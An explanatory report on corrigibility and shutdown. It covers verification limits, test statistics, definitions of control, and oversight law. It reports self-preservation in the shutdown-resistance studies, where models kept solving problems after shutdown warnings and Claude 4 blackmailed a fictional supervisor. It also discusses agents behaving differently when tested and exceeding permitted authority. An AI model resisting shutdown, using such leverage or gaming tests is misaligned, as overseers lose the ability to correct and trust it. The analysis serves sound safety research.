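| Requirement | Can a general method confirm every violation? | Can a general method confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent eventually stops after every order | No | No |
| The agent stops within ten steps of every order | Yes | No |
| The agent stops within ten steps of each of 100 specified orders | Yes | Yes, by running all 100 cases |

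A specification of obedience should include a deadline. Without one, a machine that has kept working for a week after an order to stop hasn't definitely violated the specification, because it may still stop.

Even with a time limit, a checker can't always tell quickly from the code whether a program will take a forbidden action. Pérez-Acle describes a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes well before the time limit, the program still has time to do this, which makes the prediction wrong. A checker that is right about every program must therefore spend nearly the whole time limit on some of them. In the worst case, checking the code saves little time over running the program in a sandbox and blocking the forbidden action when it occurs.

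### Verifying only what people choose to build

A common reply is that engineers don't need to verify every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement but mathematicians can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers have also proved that a whole operating system was correctly implemented. According to CSER, writing a program that is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort.

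Franco and Gershenson object that checking only selected agents shifts the difficulty to deciding which agents the method works for. This is a problem for an inspector who must accept any agent that others submit, but much less so for engineers who write their programs in a restricted form from the start, since they can recognise that form without solving the halting problem.

Pérez-Acle gives a precise condition under which a gatekeeper can work without classifying every program. It needs a checkable list that includes all the programs it must allow and none that it must refuse. The list may leave out any number of other harmless programs. Existing systems already work like this. For example, the verifier for eBPF, a way of adding small programs to the core of an operating system, admits only programs that it can prove safe.

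However, such a list can exclude many good programs. Pérez-Acle tested this on every possible machine of a simple type with three, four or five states. A rule that admitted only machines with no forbidden operation anywhere let in no unsafe machines, but it admitted only 71.9% of the safe ones with three states and 47.3% of those with five.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems from parts and operations that engineers have already proved safe. It also suggests a filter that checks each of a model's outputs and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. The filter works with any model that is certain to finish its calculation, but an agent that runs a model in a loop may never finish. The paper's solution is to stop such an agent after a fixed number of steps.

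The hardest part of their scheme is usually defining which outputs are acceptable. But this is simple for shutdown, because the only acceptable output after a stop order is a halt. A small program around the agent could enforce that rule, and engineers could verify the program without understanding the model.

A journal published a version of the work in 2025 as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. That title is too optimistic, because Melo and colleagues say that a guarantee of halting makes it possible to check a system's alignment but doesn't make the system aligned. The check could also be far too slow. A network with an L-bit input has 2ᴸ possible inputs, which is too many to test one by one even when L is only 300.

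### Control without detailed foresight

The small program that enforces a halt also shows why undecidability doesn't make control impossible. An overseer may be unable to predict anything about the agent's work, but can still prove that the work will stop after an order to halt. Similarly, feedback lets people steer systems through disturbances they can't predict.

EA Forum's *Limits to Control* defines control as one system's ability to bring another into a desired subset of its possible states. By that definition, an overseer who wants a machine off needs to know only that the order puts it in one of its off states, as with agent B.

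The proof covers only what the enforcing program controls. If the agent has already started a process on another computer, halting the agent leaves that process running. According to an EA Forum page that introduces a field of research into the limits of control, people could control a fully autonomous AI only by detecting and modelling its effects in order to correct them. When an agent's effects spread beyond the place where its overseer can stop them, the overseer therefore needs to foresee particular kinds of harm, which is much less than predicting everything the agent will do.

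### How often short tests miss a violation

The proofs of undecidability use programs designed to defeat a checker. To find out what happens with ordinary programs, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million at random and found that only 1.6% performed a forbidden operation. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, an eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Tests of at least 128 steps missed none, whatever the program's length.

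The results were very different for programs written to contradict a particular checker. Pérez-Acle tried eight checkers with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the checker that simulated the program for the whole time limit was ever right about the program written against it.

A trained AI agent is not a random program, so these percentages don't predict how often a test will miss the agent's failures. But testing works well when failures are unrelated to the test, and can fail completely when the agent's behaviour depends on the test.

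### What a perfect test record shows

Suppose an agent ignores each stop order with probability ε, independently of the others. The chance that it obeys all of n test orders is

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound on ε is the failure rate that would produce a perfect record 5% of the time. Any higher rate would produce one less often. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

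| Orders obeyed, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

The more harm an ignored order can do, the lower the bound on the failure rate has to be. To establish a bound of one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure, which is impractical if each trial takes an hour.

If an agent ignores one order out of 300 rather than none, the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

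A low failure rate can still add up to a high chance of failure over long use. An agent that ignores one order in 1,000 has only a 37% chance of obeying all of the next 1,000 orders. An agent that has passed 300 tests without a failure might still have a failure rate of nearly 1%, and at that rate it would almost certainly ignore at least one of 1,000 orders. To be 95% confident that an agent has at least a 95% chance of obeying 1,000 orders in a row, a tester would need about 58,000 trials without a failure.

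These calculations require independent trials drawn from the situations in which the overseer will use the agent. At temperature zero, giving the same order in the same situation 300 times provides little more evidence than giving it once. The repetitions might reveal an effect of server load, but not how the agent responds to a different order. Similarly, 300 runs of agent D with one seed amount to a single trial, because each run needs a fresh seed to count separately.

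### Systematic and random failures

Two agents with the same failure rate can be very different to control. Agent C ignores 1% of orders at random. A payments agent might instead spend 1% of its time making transfers, ignore every order it receives during them, and obey all the others. A test that gives orders at random times will measure the same failure rate for both.

To separate the two kinds of failure, let θ be the probability that the agent ignores an order in a particular situation. Its average over all situations is ε. The variance of the test results, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, then splits into two parts:

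ε(1 − ε) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ).

E[θ(1 − θ)] is the random part, from chance within each situation, and Var(θ) is the systematic part, from differences between situations. The table adds a mixed agent that, in 2% of situations, ignores half of its orders. It obeys every other order.

| Agent | Failure rate | Random part | Systematic part | Chance that a repeated order also fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
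| C | 1% | 0.0099 | 0 | 1% |
| Mixed agent | 1% | 0.0050 | 0.0049 | 50% |
| Payments agent | 1% | 0 | 0.0099 | 100% |

The last column assumes that the situation hasn't changed when the overseer repeats the order. A tester can estimate the column's values by returning the agent to the same situation after each failure and repeating the order with a fresh random draw.

Systematic failures are usually worse for control. Repeating an order works well on agent C but does nothing while the payments agent is making a transfer. If a company runs 1,000 copies of each agent and a fault makes every payments agent start the same bad transfer, all 1,000 will ignore an order to stop. About ten copies of agent C would ignore the order, and a second order would probably stop those.

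Random failures matter more when there is no time for a second order. They are also harder to repair, because no particular situation causes them. By contrast, once an overseer discovers the pattern in the payments agent's failures, they can block transfers or give the order before a transfer begins.

Consistency and predictability also need separate measurements. An agent is consistent if it gives the same result when a tester repeats a situation. The payments agent is perfectly consistent, but its failures will surprise an overseer who doesn't know what triggers them.

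The Brier score is one measure of predictability. An overseer forecasts the probability of failure before each order, and the score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. An overseer who always forecasts 1% will score 0.0099 on average for each of the three agents. One who knows θ in every situation will average 0 for the payments agent, 0.0050 for the mixed agent and 0.0099 for agent C. The best possible average score therefore equals the random part, and the systematic part is how much an overseer could lower the score from 0.0099 by knowing the agent better.

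At a lower temperature, uncertainty about a language model's output comes less from random sampling and more from how the order is worded. The model can therefore look more consistent in repeated tests even if it fails to follow just as many orders.

### Forecasting failures that are too rare to see

When a tester counts only whether an agent obeyed, each success gives very little information. A language model's token probabilities can reveal more. If the model obeyed but gave a 1% probability to a token that would have continued the work, the tester has found a situation where the model will sometimes disobey.

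Suppose a tester records the probability of disobedience for 1,000 prompts and finds the following pattern.

| Probability of disobedience | Number of prompts above it |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1 |

Prompts that are a hundred times more likely to make the model disobey are ten times rarer. If the pattern continues, about one prompt in 10,000 will make disobedience nearly certain, and the average failure rate will be about one in 5,000. A tester who ran 1,000 prompts once each would then have an 82% chance of seeing no failures. A million prompts in ordinary use would produce about 200 failures, roughly half of them from prompts on which the model nearly always disobeys.

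The forecast depends on the pattern continuing beyond the test data, which nobody can confirm from the same data. It also depends on people giving the agent the same kinds of prompt. A model may have many ways to carry on working, so the probability of a single token can understate the risk. Such forecasts are useful for deciding where to test next but are weaker evidence than the same number of actual trials.

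### When an agent behaves differently in tests

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate only under the conditions of the test. Overseers care about P(stop | do(told)) in ordinary use, which can differ from its value in the test if the agent responds to signs that it is being tested.

Suppose an agent ignores 10% of stop orders in ordinary use but obeys every order when it detects a test, which it does in 90% of tests. Its failure rate in tests will be only 1%. If it detects every test, it will pass them all, and more tests of the same kind will make the overseer mistakenly more confident that it reliably obeys stop orders.

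This can happen without the agent planning to deceive anyone. Test orders may be shorter or clearer than real ones, or may arrive when the agent has little work left to do. Melo and colleagues also discuss a more worrying possibility, in which a large model learns to pursue the intended objective during training and switches to a different one in use.

Overseers can reduce the problem by giving some stop orders at random times during ordinary work and recording how the agent responds. This interrupts some work, but it tests the agent under real working conditions. The results still provide little evidence of how the agent would respond in emergencies, which are rare and may look different from anything in its normal routine.

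### Shutdown tests on thirteen models

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues measured what language models do when a shutdown would interrupt their work. Thorstad calls this the most comprehensive existing assessment of resistance to shutdown. The researchers gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, the model received a message that its next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

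The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When Grok 4 was told to allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the task, the rate was still 67%. It fell to 2% when the model was told that this instruction took priority over all others.

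The original rates of 88% to 95% are weak evidence of disobedience, because the models had instructions to finish a task and a warning that they would be shut down, but no instruction to allow the shutdown. Grok 4's 72% is much stronger evidence, because by then the model had that instruction. Even a rate of 0% leaves some doubt. If it came from 100 independent runs, for example, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

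Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied in 2025 that unclear instructions explained much of the behaviour. Thorstad reports that when they told three leading models that the way to shut themselves down was to continue asking for the next task, the resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when they gave the models a reason for the shutdown, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them.

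These results make a drive for self-preservation an unlikely explanation, since a model with such a drive should have resisted more when it learned that it would be replaced. But they don't show that the models are reliably obedient. They show that a change of wording can matter a lot, and someone who has to stop an agent in a hurry may give a short, unclear order with no explanation. This dependence on wording is a systematic weakness, which the overseer can fix by writing and testing standard orders in advance.

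Thorstad adds that this was a single study of a single task, that the task involved no significant harm, and that most of the remaining resistance came from one model. He accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but thinks the evidence is far too weak to show that future systems would do so when the result would be a catastrophe. The three models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones, so the exact rates are mostly of historical interest.

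Thorstad describes a separate experiment that tested whether a model would interfere with the decision to shut it down. Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. A test that counts responses to stop orders would not detect this kind of failure.

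### A release decision based on reliability

Developers have to decide how much unreliability to accept before they release a model. Suppose internal tests show that a new model usually does only what its users have permitted, but sometimes goes beyond that.

A developer could hold back a model that can follow its limits but doesn't do so reliably enough. A public release makes that standard harder to meet because the model handles far more tasks. If a model exceeds its authority once in 100,000 tasks, a tester who runs 1,000 tasks has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the same model handled ten million tasks a day after release, it would exceed its authority about 100 times daily.

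## Whether vague control terms hold back corrigibility

Researchers have to agree on what counts as obeying before they can measure how often an agent obeys. Some think vague terms are why corrigibility has no accepted specification. Others point out that exact definitions already exist and say the difficulty is in meeting them.

### One word for several properties

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, suggested the word "corrigible" in a Facebook comment in May 2014, using its dictionary meaning, "capable of being corrected." Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) already had the idea and needed a name for it. Soares and colleagues published their criteria for corrigibility in 2015.

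In 2019 Koen Holtman, an independent researcher, wrote down six mathematical properties, five of them from the 2015 paper, then constructed an agent and proved that it has all six under stated conditions. He assumed that readers would connect "corrigibility" with the 2015 list. By the end of the year he had found that people used the word for very different things, and when he surveyed its uses from 2015 to 2021, he concluded that its meanings had diverged further. He gave up trying to restore a single meaning and now avoids the word in technical papers as much as he can.

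The reaction to Holtman's proof shows the trouble this confusion can cause. His abstract described a safety layer that adds corrigibility to arbitrarily advanced agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who had not yet read the paper, said he would be very surprised if it did what the abstract claimed. Alexander Turner, who had read about six pages, objected that Holtman had proved a formal property that might match corrigible behaviour in certain situations. Turner used the word much more broadly, to describe an agent that knows its own motives may be flawed and therefore defers to people. In his own work he writes POWER in capitals for a mathematical quantity, to distinguish it from power in the everyday sense. Holtman thought such a precaution was more than mathematical writing normally requires, and pointed out that his abstract limited the result to "non-hostile universes".

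A different name for Holtman's property would have ended that part of the argument, but he and Turner also disagreed about accidental presses of the stop button. Turner asked how an agent could tell a human pressing the button from a rock falling on it. Holtman's agent doesn't try to, and any press stops it. Holtman would rather accept an occasional unwanted stop than trust a classifier to recognise humans in every emergency.

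Turner also doubted that engineers could reliably identify an event such as "someone is pressing the off switch" in a very capable system's learned model of the world. Holtman replied that engineers do this routinely with existing systems, and that they could test a system and then keep it in similar conditions. Turner answered that people might not survive the test. By then both understood what Holtman had proved, so better terminology wouldn't have resolved their disagreement.

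### Losing something nobody has defined

Policymakers have a similar problem with "loss of control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, found no definition that officials could use to decide whether control had been lost. Other industries were little help because the phrase has different meanings even within one industry. In aviation, it can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path or that a remote pilot can't command a drone. In the nuclear industry, it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source.

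Definitions of AI loss of control differ on how capable the system has to be, whether losing oversight is the same as losing control, and whether people can get control back. The definition in a bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Read literally, it covers every case where agent C ignores a stop order, even if a second order stops C a moment later. The International AI Safety Report's definition excludes such cases because it requires "no clear path to regaining control", and C's overseer plainly has a path.

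Stix and colleagues worry that officials will raise the alarm over trivial events and miss early signs of serious ones. They propose three degrees of loss of control, based on how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. Most of C's ignored orders would be deviations at worst. The boundaries are deliberately inexact. The chart behind them places twelve scenarios from the literature by economic impact, a crude stand-in for both severity and persistence.

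*Signals in the Noise* (2026), which looks at how public information could reveal loss-of-control events, quotes a policy practitioner who calls the term "poorly defined to date". It notes that a chatbot getting round a guardrail technically counts as loss of control.

This shows that the term is loose, but it's weak evidence that the looseness is holding back corrigibility. The three degrees sort events by the damage they do, whereas corrigibility concerns how an agent is disposed to respond to correction. An engineer who knew exactly which events counted as strict loss of control still wouldn't know how to build an agent that accepts correction. Stix and colleagues also give practical advice without settling what control is. They recommend limiting where developers deploy a system, what it can affect and what it has permission to do.

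Chin and colleagues criticize writers on loss of control, including Stix and colleagues, for rarely saying what control people had before they lost it. Chin and colleagues define control as setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them, but leave the meaning of "reliably" to the context. C's overseer can reliably stop it if the context calls for 95% reliability, but not if it calls for 99.9%. The overseer can easily fill this gap by working out how much harm an ignored order would do and choosing a required percentage, and doing so won't change C.

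More importantly, their definition makes control a matter of what people can achieve, with or without power over a particular machine. People might keep control of what they care about without commanding every AI system. They might also lose it to systems that nobody would call disobedient, for example when fake AI-generated evidence overwhelms the courts. A perfectly corrigible agent could write some of that evidence if its overseer asked it to. Making this sense of control more precise would therefore not specify corrigibility.

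### Exact definitions that leave the problem standing

Soares and colleagues' formal requirements for the shutdown problem are fairly clear. The agent must shut down when someone presses the button, must not prevent the press, must not cause it, must ensure that any new agents it creates are corrigible too, and must otherwise pursue its normal goal. Even with these requirements spelled out, they couldn't find a utility function that met all five.

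*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) claims that its method can convert any goal into one that meets four of these requirements, with an extension for the one about new agents. Because the requirements are clearly worded, other researchers can check that claim against them. Of Carey and Everitt's three conditions, however, the paper claims only obedience for the method. Whether the agent keeps the overseer well informed and makes shutdown harmless depends on its original goal. If that goal gives the agent no reason to inform its overseer, the agent might stop when told to but leave the overseer unaware that they should tell it to stop.

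Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition is exact but hard to use, because applying it requires a complete description of what the human values, which rewriting the definition wouldn't supply.

Other disagreements are about what training does. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes designing an agent that stays indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem, and sets out a dispute over whether ordinary training would come close to producing one. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argues that corrigibility is a broad basin, in which a roughly corrigible agent helps people make it more so. Training that rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could plausibly produce a roughly corrigible agent. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, examined whether training tends to produce agents that scheme to protect their goals, and left the question open. According to *The Veto Variable*, no existing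 result decides between these possibilities.

A theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, which Thorstad discusses, addresses a similar question. It concerns an agent in a situation it never met in training, where it can shut down or move to other unfamiliar states. For any reward function that makes shutting down the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to produces a second function. Under this second function, shutting down is no longer best if the agent gives enough weight to future rewards. Both functions fit the training data equally well because training never tested the two swapped rewards. If the agent is equally likely to learn either function, the probability that it favours shutdown is at most one half, and each further state that the agent can keep returning to lowers that limit.

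Thorstad rejects the assumption that the two are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one. He argues that current AI systems also generalise from what they have learned, so an agent trained to respect ordinary requests might well respect an unfamiliar request to shut down. This is a good objection to treating every untested reward as equally likely, but it doesn't show how reliably a particular model will generalise. Researchers would have to train and test models to find that out.

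Too few people may also be working on corrigibility. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, told Robert Wiblin in a podcast interview that effectively nobody was working on it full-time.

### A simple idea without a formula

Harms agrees with parts of both sides. He thinks corrigibility is a single, fairly simple idea that people can grasp intuitively, and that obedience, openness and caution all follow from it. He also thinks nobody has captured it mathematically. In his view, Soares and colleagues went wrong by treating the parts of corrigibility separately, like someone who builds an animal one organ at a time and finds each unfinished version dead.

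Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose training language models to have the one overriding goal of empowering their overseers to guide and correct them. They avoid the word "corrigibility" when explaining this goal to a model, because models have learned to associate it with ethical reasoning and with balancing the interests of different groups, neither of which Potham and Harms want. They use the invented word "anapartistic" instead and explain it through short stories.

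In one story, an overseer tells an agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, but the agent gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. This is not anapartistic, because the agent is pursuing something other than the overseer's ability to direct it. In another story, an agent finds the refrigerator door open, closes it and tells the overseer. This counts as anapartistic, because an overseer who wanted the food warm can still warm it later, but nobody can undo spoilage.

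This is the clearest example of the word itself causing a problem. It also shows that researchers can work around the problem with little effort, although the paper is a research plan and doesn't report whether models trained on such stories behave as intended.

One of the plan's training methods would reward a model according to a formula for corrigibility that Harms published in 2024. The formula starts with a measure of a person's power. Let v and v′ be two sets of values drawn at random. Then

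power = E[v(outcome) if the person's actions express v] − E[v(outcome) if their actions express v′].

The person's real values are v′ in both terms, so the comparison measures only what their actions achieve. An AI therefore can't raise the score by reading the person's mind and ignoring what they do.

Harms illustrates this with a queen called Alice, who rates pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite dish 90% of the time and each of the others 5%. The table shows her power when different servants bring her food. The comparison value is 13.3, the average of her three ratings, except with the mind-reading servants, who make the two terms of the formula equal.

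| Servants | Average value of her meal | Alice's power |
|---|---|---|
| Bring what she orders 70% of the time, and each other dish 15% | 44.5 | 31.2 |
| Always bring what she orders | 70 | 56.7 |
| Ignore her orders and bring her favourite by reading her body language | 80 | 0 |

The mind-reading servants serve Alice the best meals but leave her with no power. Like the user of Carey and Everitt's manipulative chatbot, she gets what she wants without being in control.

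To turn this into a score for corrigibility, Harms measured how much an AI increases its overseer's power compared with doing nothing. He multiplied this by how closely the overseer's values match what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. The second factor was meant to discourage manipulation, but Harms acknowledged from the start that it was too blunt, since it would penalise an AI for talking to someone about the history of philosophy. He later agreed with a reader that it would also discourage the AI from protecting its overseer against manipulation by others.

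In 2025 Harms found a much worse flaw in the measure of power. Suppose a customer is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee, and each order perfectly reveals the customer's values. The preferred drink is worth 1, the other is worth 0 and poison is worth −10. A waiter who always brings what the customer orders scores 1 when v and v′ differ and 0 when they are the same, for an average of 0.5.

Now suppose the waiter can tell what customers really want. He brings the order if it doesn't match their wishes and poison if it does. When v and v′ differ, the first term of the formula is 1, because the order doesn't match the real values and he brings it. The second term is −10, because the order matches the values and he brings poison, so the difference is 11. When v and v′ are the same, both terms are −10 and the difference is 0. The average is 5.5, so the formula ranks this waiter higher by a wide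 margin, even though real customers usually order what they want and would nearly always get poison.

Removing the subtracted term would fix this, but the AI might then respond to an unclear instruction by doing whatever suits most of the possible values, such as gathering power until the instruction became clearer. Harms recommends discarding the formula. He says none of the researchers who had read his work seemed to have noticed the problem, though few had checked the mathematics closely.

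Harms had already argued against formalising corrigibility too early, because an explicit measure can stop people from noticing a better idea close by. He trusts people more to spot bad behaviour in a concrete story than to write the right equation. His own mistake supports him, since a system trained to maximise his formula would have learned to do almost the opposite of what he meant. But he could find the mistake only because he had written the idea down as mathematics. A collection of stories might have an equally serious gap that nobody can find by algebra. So researchers can learn a lot from a formula about what their idea implies, long before it would be safe to train anything on it.

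He has also become more doubtful about Christiano's basin. Two agents can be almost equally corrigible and have very different internal workings, so getting from one to the other may take a large change to the software, which could easily make the agent less corrigible. He expects visible faults to disappear well before the agent is robustly corrigible, which would leave engineers with nothing to correct. These problems with improving an agent would remain even if everyone accepted his definition.

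### Five statements, four agents

If vague terms were the main obstacle to corrigibility, the differences between statements of the goal should come mostly from how they use words. We can check this with the four imaginary agents.

Soares and colleagues' informal criteria, Carey and Everitt's shutdown instructability and Nayebi's five components are three statements of the goal. Thornley gives another in *The Shutdown Problem*, where he asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

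Thorstad changes this in three ways. He replaces the button with any request to shut down, allows the agent to encourage such requests, and requires the right behaviour only in specified circumstances. When he assesses arguments about existential risk, those are the circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

The table treats a stop order as both a button press and a request, and covers cases where stopping matters. It includes only what follows from the descriptions of the agents.

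| Statement | A: no input for a stop order | B: always stops | C: stops 99% of the time by chance | D: stops with 99% of seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues | Unclear, as it may tolerate being unplugged | Meets the part about stopping | Unclear, as the criteria give no rate | Unclear, as the criteria give no rate |
| Thornley | Fails | Meets the part about stopping | Fails | Fails with some seeds |
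| Thorstad | Fails | Meets the part about stopping | Fails | Fails with some seeds |
| Carey and Everitt | Fails | Obedient | Fails | Fails across seeds |
| Nayebi | Fails | Fails if it acts before its overseer can decide | The model leaves out this kind of fault | The model leaves out this kind of fault |

None of the agents definitely passes any of the five. For B, this is because its description doesn't cover honesty, repairs or new agents. A clearer definition of corrigibility wouldn't provide that information.

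### Which disagreements a dictionary could settle

Some of the differences in the table come from wording. Under the 2015 criteria, an agent must "tolerate" attempts to turn it off. If agent A has no action that protects its power cable, it tolerates being unplugged in the sense that it can't resist, but it doesn't respond to orders. Anyone using the criteria can settle this by stating whether turning an agent off includes cutting its power.

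The 2015 criteria don't settle C's case because they don't give a failure rate. Adding one would settle it, although people would still have to decide how much risk to accept. D's case depends on whether the specification applies to the program with all its possible seeds or to one installed copy, whose fixed seed might never produce a failure.

Other disagreements are about what an agent should do, and more careful wording would not resolve them. Suppose B realises that its work is about to black out a city and asks its overseer to shut it down. Thornley's statement forbids this, because B is trying to cause its own shutdown, but Thorstad's allows it. Thornley's reason is that an agent that wants to be shut down might behave badly to make people press the button. Thorstad's is that an agent should be free to warn people about a catastrophe.

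Nayebi's treatment of B also reflects a substantive difference between two kinds of control. B stops whenever someone tells it to, but nothing in its description makes it wait for a decision before it acts. Nayebi's deference score requires it to wait. An overseer who can stop a payment agent at any time may still be too late to prevent a particular payment, whereas one who decides on each payment in advance can prevent it but has to give constant attention.

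Nayebi's model has no faulty switches, so it leaves out one way that C and D can fail. Either agent could wait for every decision, tell the truth and leave the switch alone, yet still carry on after one stop order in a hundred. The model's definition of deference is precise, but it doesn't cover this fault, which is the one an overseer of C most needs to know about.

Thorstad's restriction to particular circumstances changes whether some agents meet his first requirement. An agent that only runs a thermostat will never be in a situation where its actions lead to an existential catastrophe, so it trivially meets the catastrophic version of that requirement. The models that kept solving maths problems after a shutdown warning don't violate that version either, but they do violate a general requirement to stop on request, at least when they had been instructed to allow shutdown. Naming the circumstances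 therefore prevents confusion between evidence of everyday disobedience and evidence for a catastrophe, but it leaves open how often such disobedience leads to catastrophe.

The term "manipulation" is the strongest evidence for the charge of vagueness. Soares and colleagues forbid manipulation without defining it. Suppose B's overseer is about to order it to stop, and B truthfully mentions that the overseer's car is being towed. The overseer runs outside and never gives the order. B gets the highest score for truthfulness under Nayebi's scheme, because every message was true. Under Carey and Everitt's scheme, B has failed to ensure vigilance if stopping it would have been better. Harms's attempt to measure changes in a person's values might detect nothing, because the overseer still wants the same things.

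A stricter rule forbidding any message that makes a stop order less likely would also force B to stay silent when the overseer was about to stop it because of a misunderstanding. An honest explanation and a calculated distraction can both prevent the order, and researchers don't yet have a general way to tell them apart. They could quickly agree on a failure rate for C, but to agree on a definition of manipulation, they would have to work out which kinds of influence a person should accept, which is a large part of the original problem.

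### Meaningful human control of weapons

Diplomats have used the term "meaningful human control" for more than a decade without an agreed definition. Article 36, a British campaign group, called in 2013 for such control over individual attacks by autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Governments could discuss the term, and many could endorse it, before agreeing on what it required.

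In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control, adapting Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that people can trace what the system does to at least one person who understands its capabilities and understands that they are morally responsible for its effects.

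Neither condition requires a working stop order. If agent A's table always gives the response that its designers had good reason to want, and one of them understands it and their responsibility for it, A could be under meaningful human control even though no order can stop it. Agent B has a perfect off switch but might not be under meaningful human control, because it fails the tracing condition if its work is so complex that nobody understands its likely effects. These results are almost the opposite of those for corrigibility because the two conditions are mainly about moral responsibility.

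Predictability also matters more for weapons. A commander can't call back a missile after it hits, so they have to judge its effects before launching it. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, though people can disagree about what counts as "sufficiently". Such a rule could still allow weapons that behave partly at random. Artillery shells land at random within a roughly known area, and a commander can check whether there are civilians in it. The commander has to foresee the range of possible effects, which they can do for some stochastic weapons but not for some deterministic ones.

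Governments have not even agreed to use Article 36's phrase. Since 2012, US policy has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In the main UN talks, held in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a group of government experts works by consensus. The group's guiding principles of 2019 don't mention meaningful human control, and its drafts from 2024 and 2025 refer to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group has to prepare elements of a possible agreement for the convention's review conference in November 2026, so in early October governments still had to decide what to do with its work.

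Vague wording has allowed governments that want a ban and governments that oppose one to work on the same text. It has not settled whether a person must approve each target or whether it is enough to limit the weapon's area, running time and types of target. A narrower term would have made this disagreement obvious earlier but probably wouldn't have resolved it, since governments differ over which weapons they want to keep.

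### Human oversight in Article 14

The European Union wrote a similarly open-ended term into law. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to interpret and override the system's outputs, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice), and bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

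These requirements overlap with shutdown instructability. The stop button corresponds to obedience, awareness of automation bias is part of vigilance, and the safe state resembles caution. But Article 14 mostly requires providers to make good oversight possible, whereas Carey and Everitt require an agent to ensure its overseer is vigilant. A provider could comply by supplying clear displays, instructions and a good stop button, even if a tired employee later approves everything.

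Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes human oversight measures depend on a system's risks, autonomy and context. This allows one rule to cover software that ranks job applicants and software that helps to run a power grid, which need very different kinds of oversight. The article doesn't specify how quickly a system must stop, how often the stop button may fail, or how many decisions one person can properly review in an hour.

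Legislators were more exact where they had a specific worry. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum are exempt. An inspector can easily check whether two people confirmed a match, but can't easily check whether either of them thought about it.

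The Act leaves much of the remaining detail to technical standards, and this has caused delay. Article 14 was due to apply to the main list of high-risk uses from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the standards weren't ready. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amending law had entered into force. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as machinery.

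The loose wording of Article 14 has caused a practical problem, because companies can't easily test a product against a requirement without a threshold. A provider whose stop button works 99% of the time, like agent C's, can't tell from the article alone whether that is good enough.
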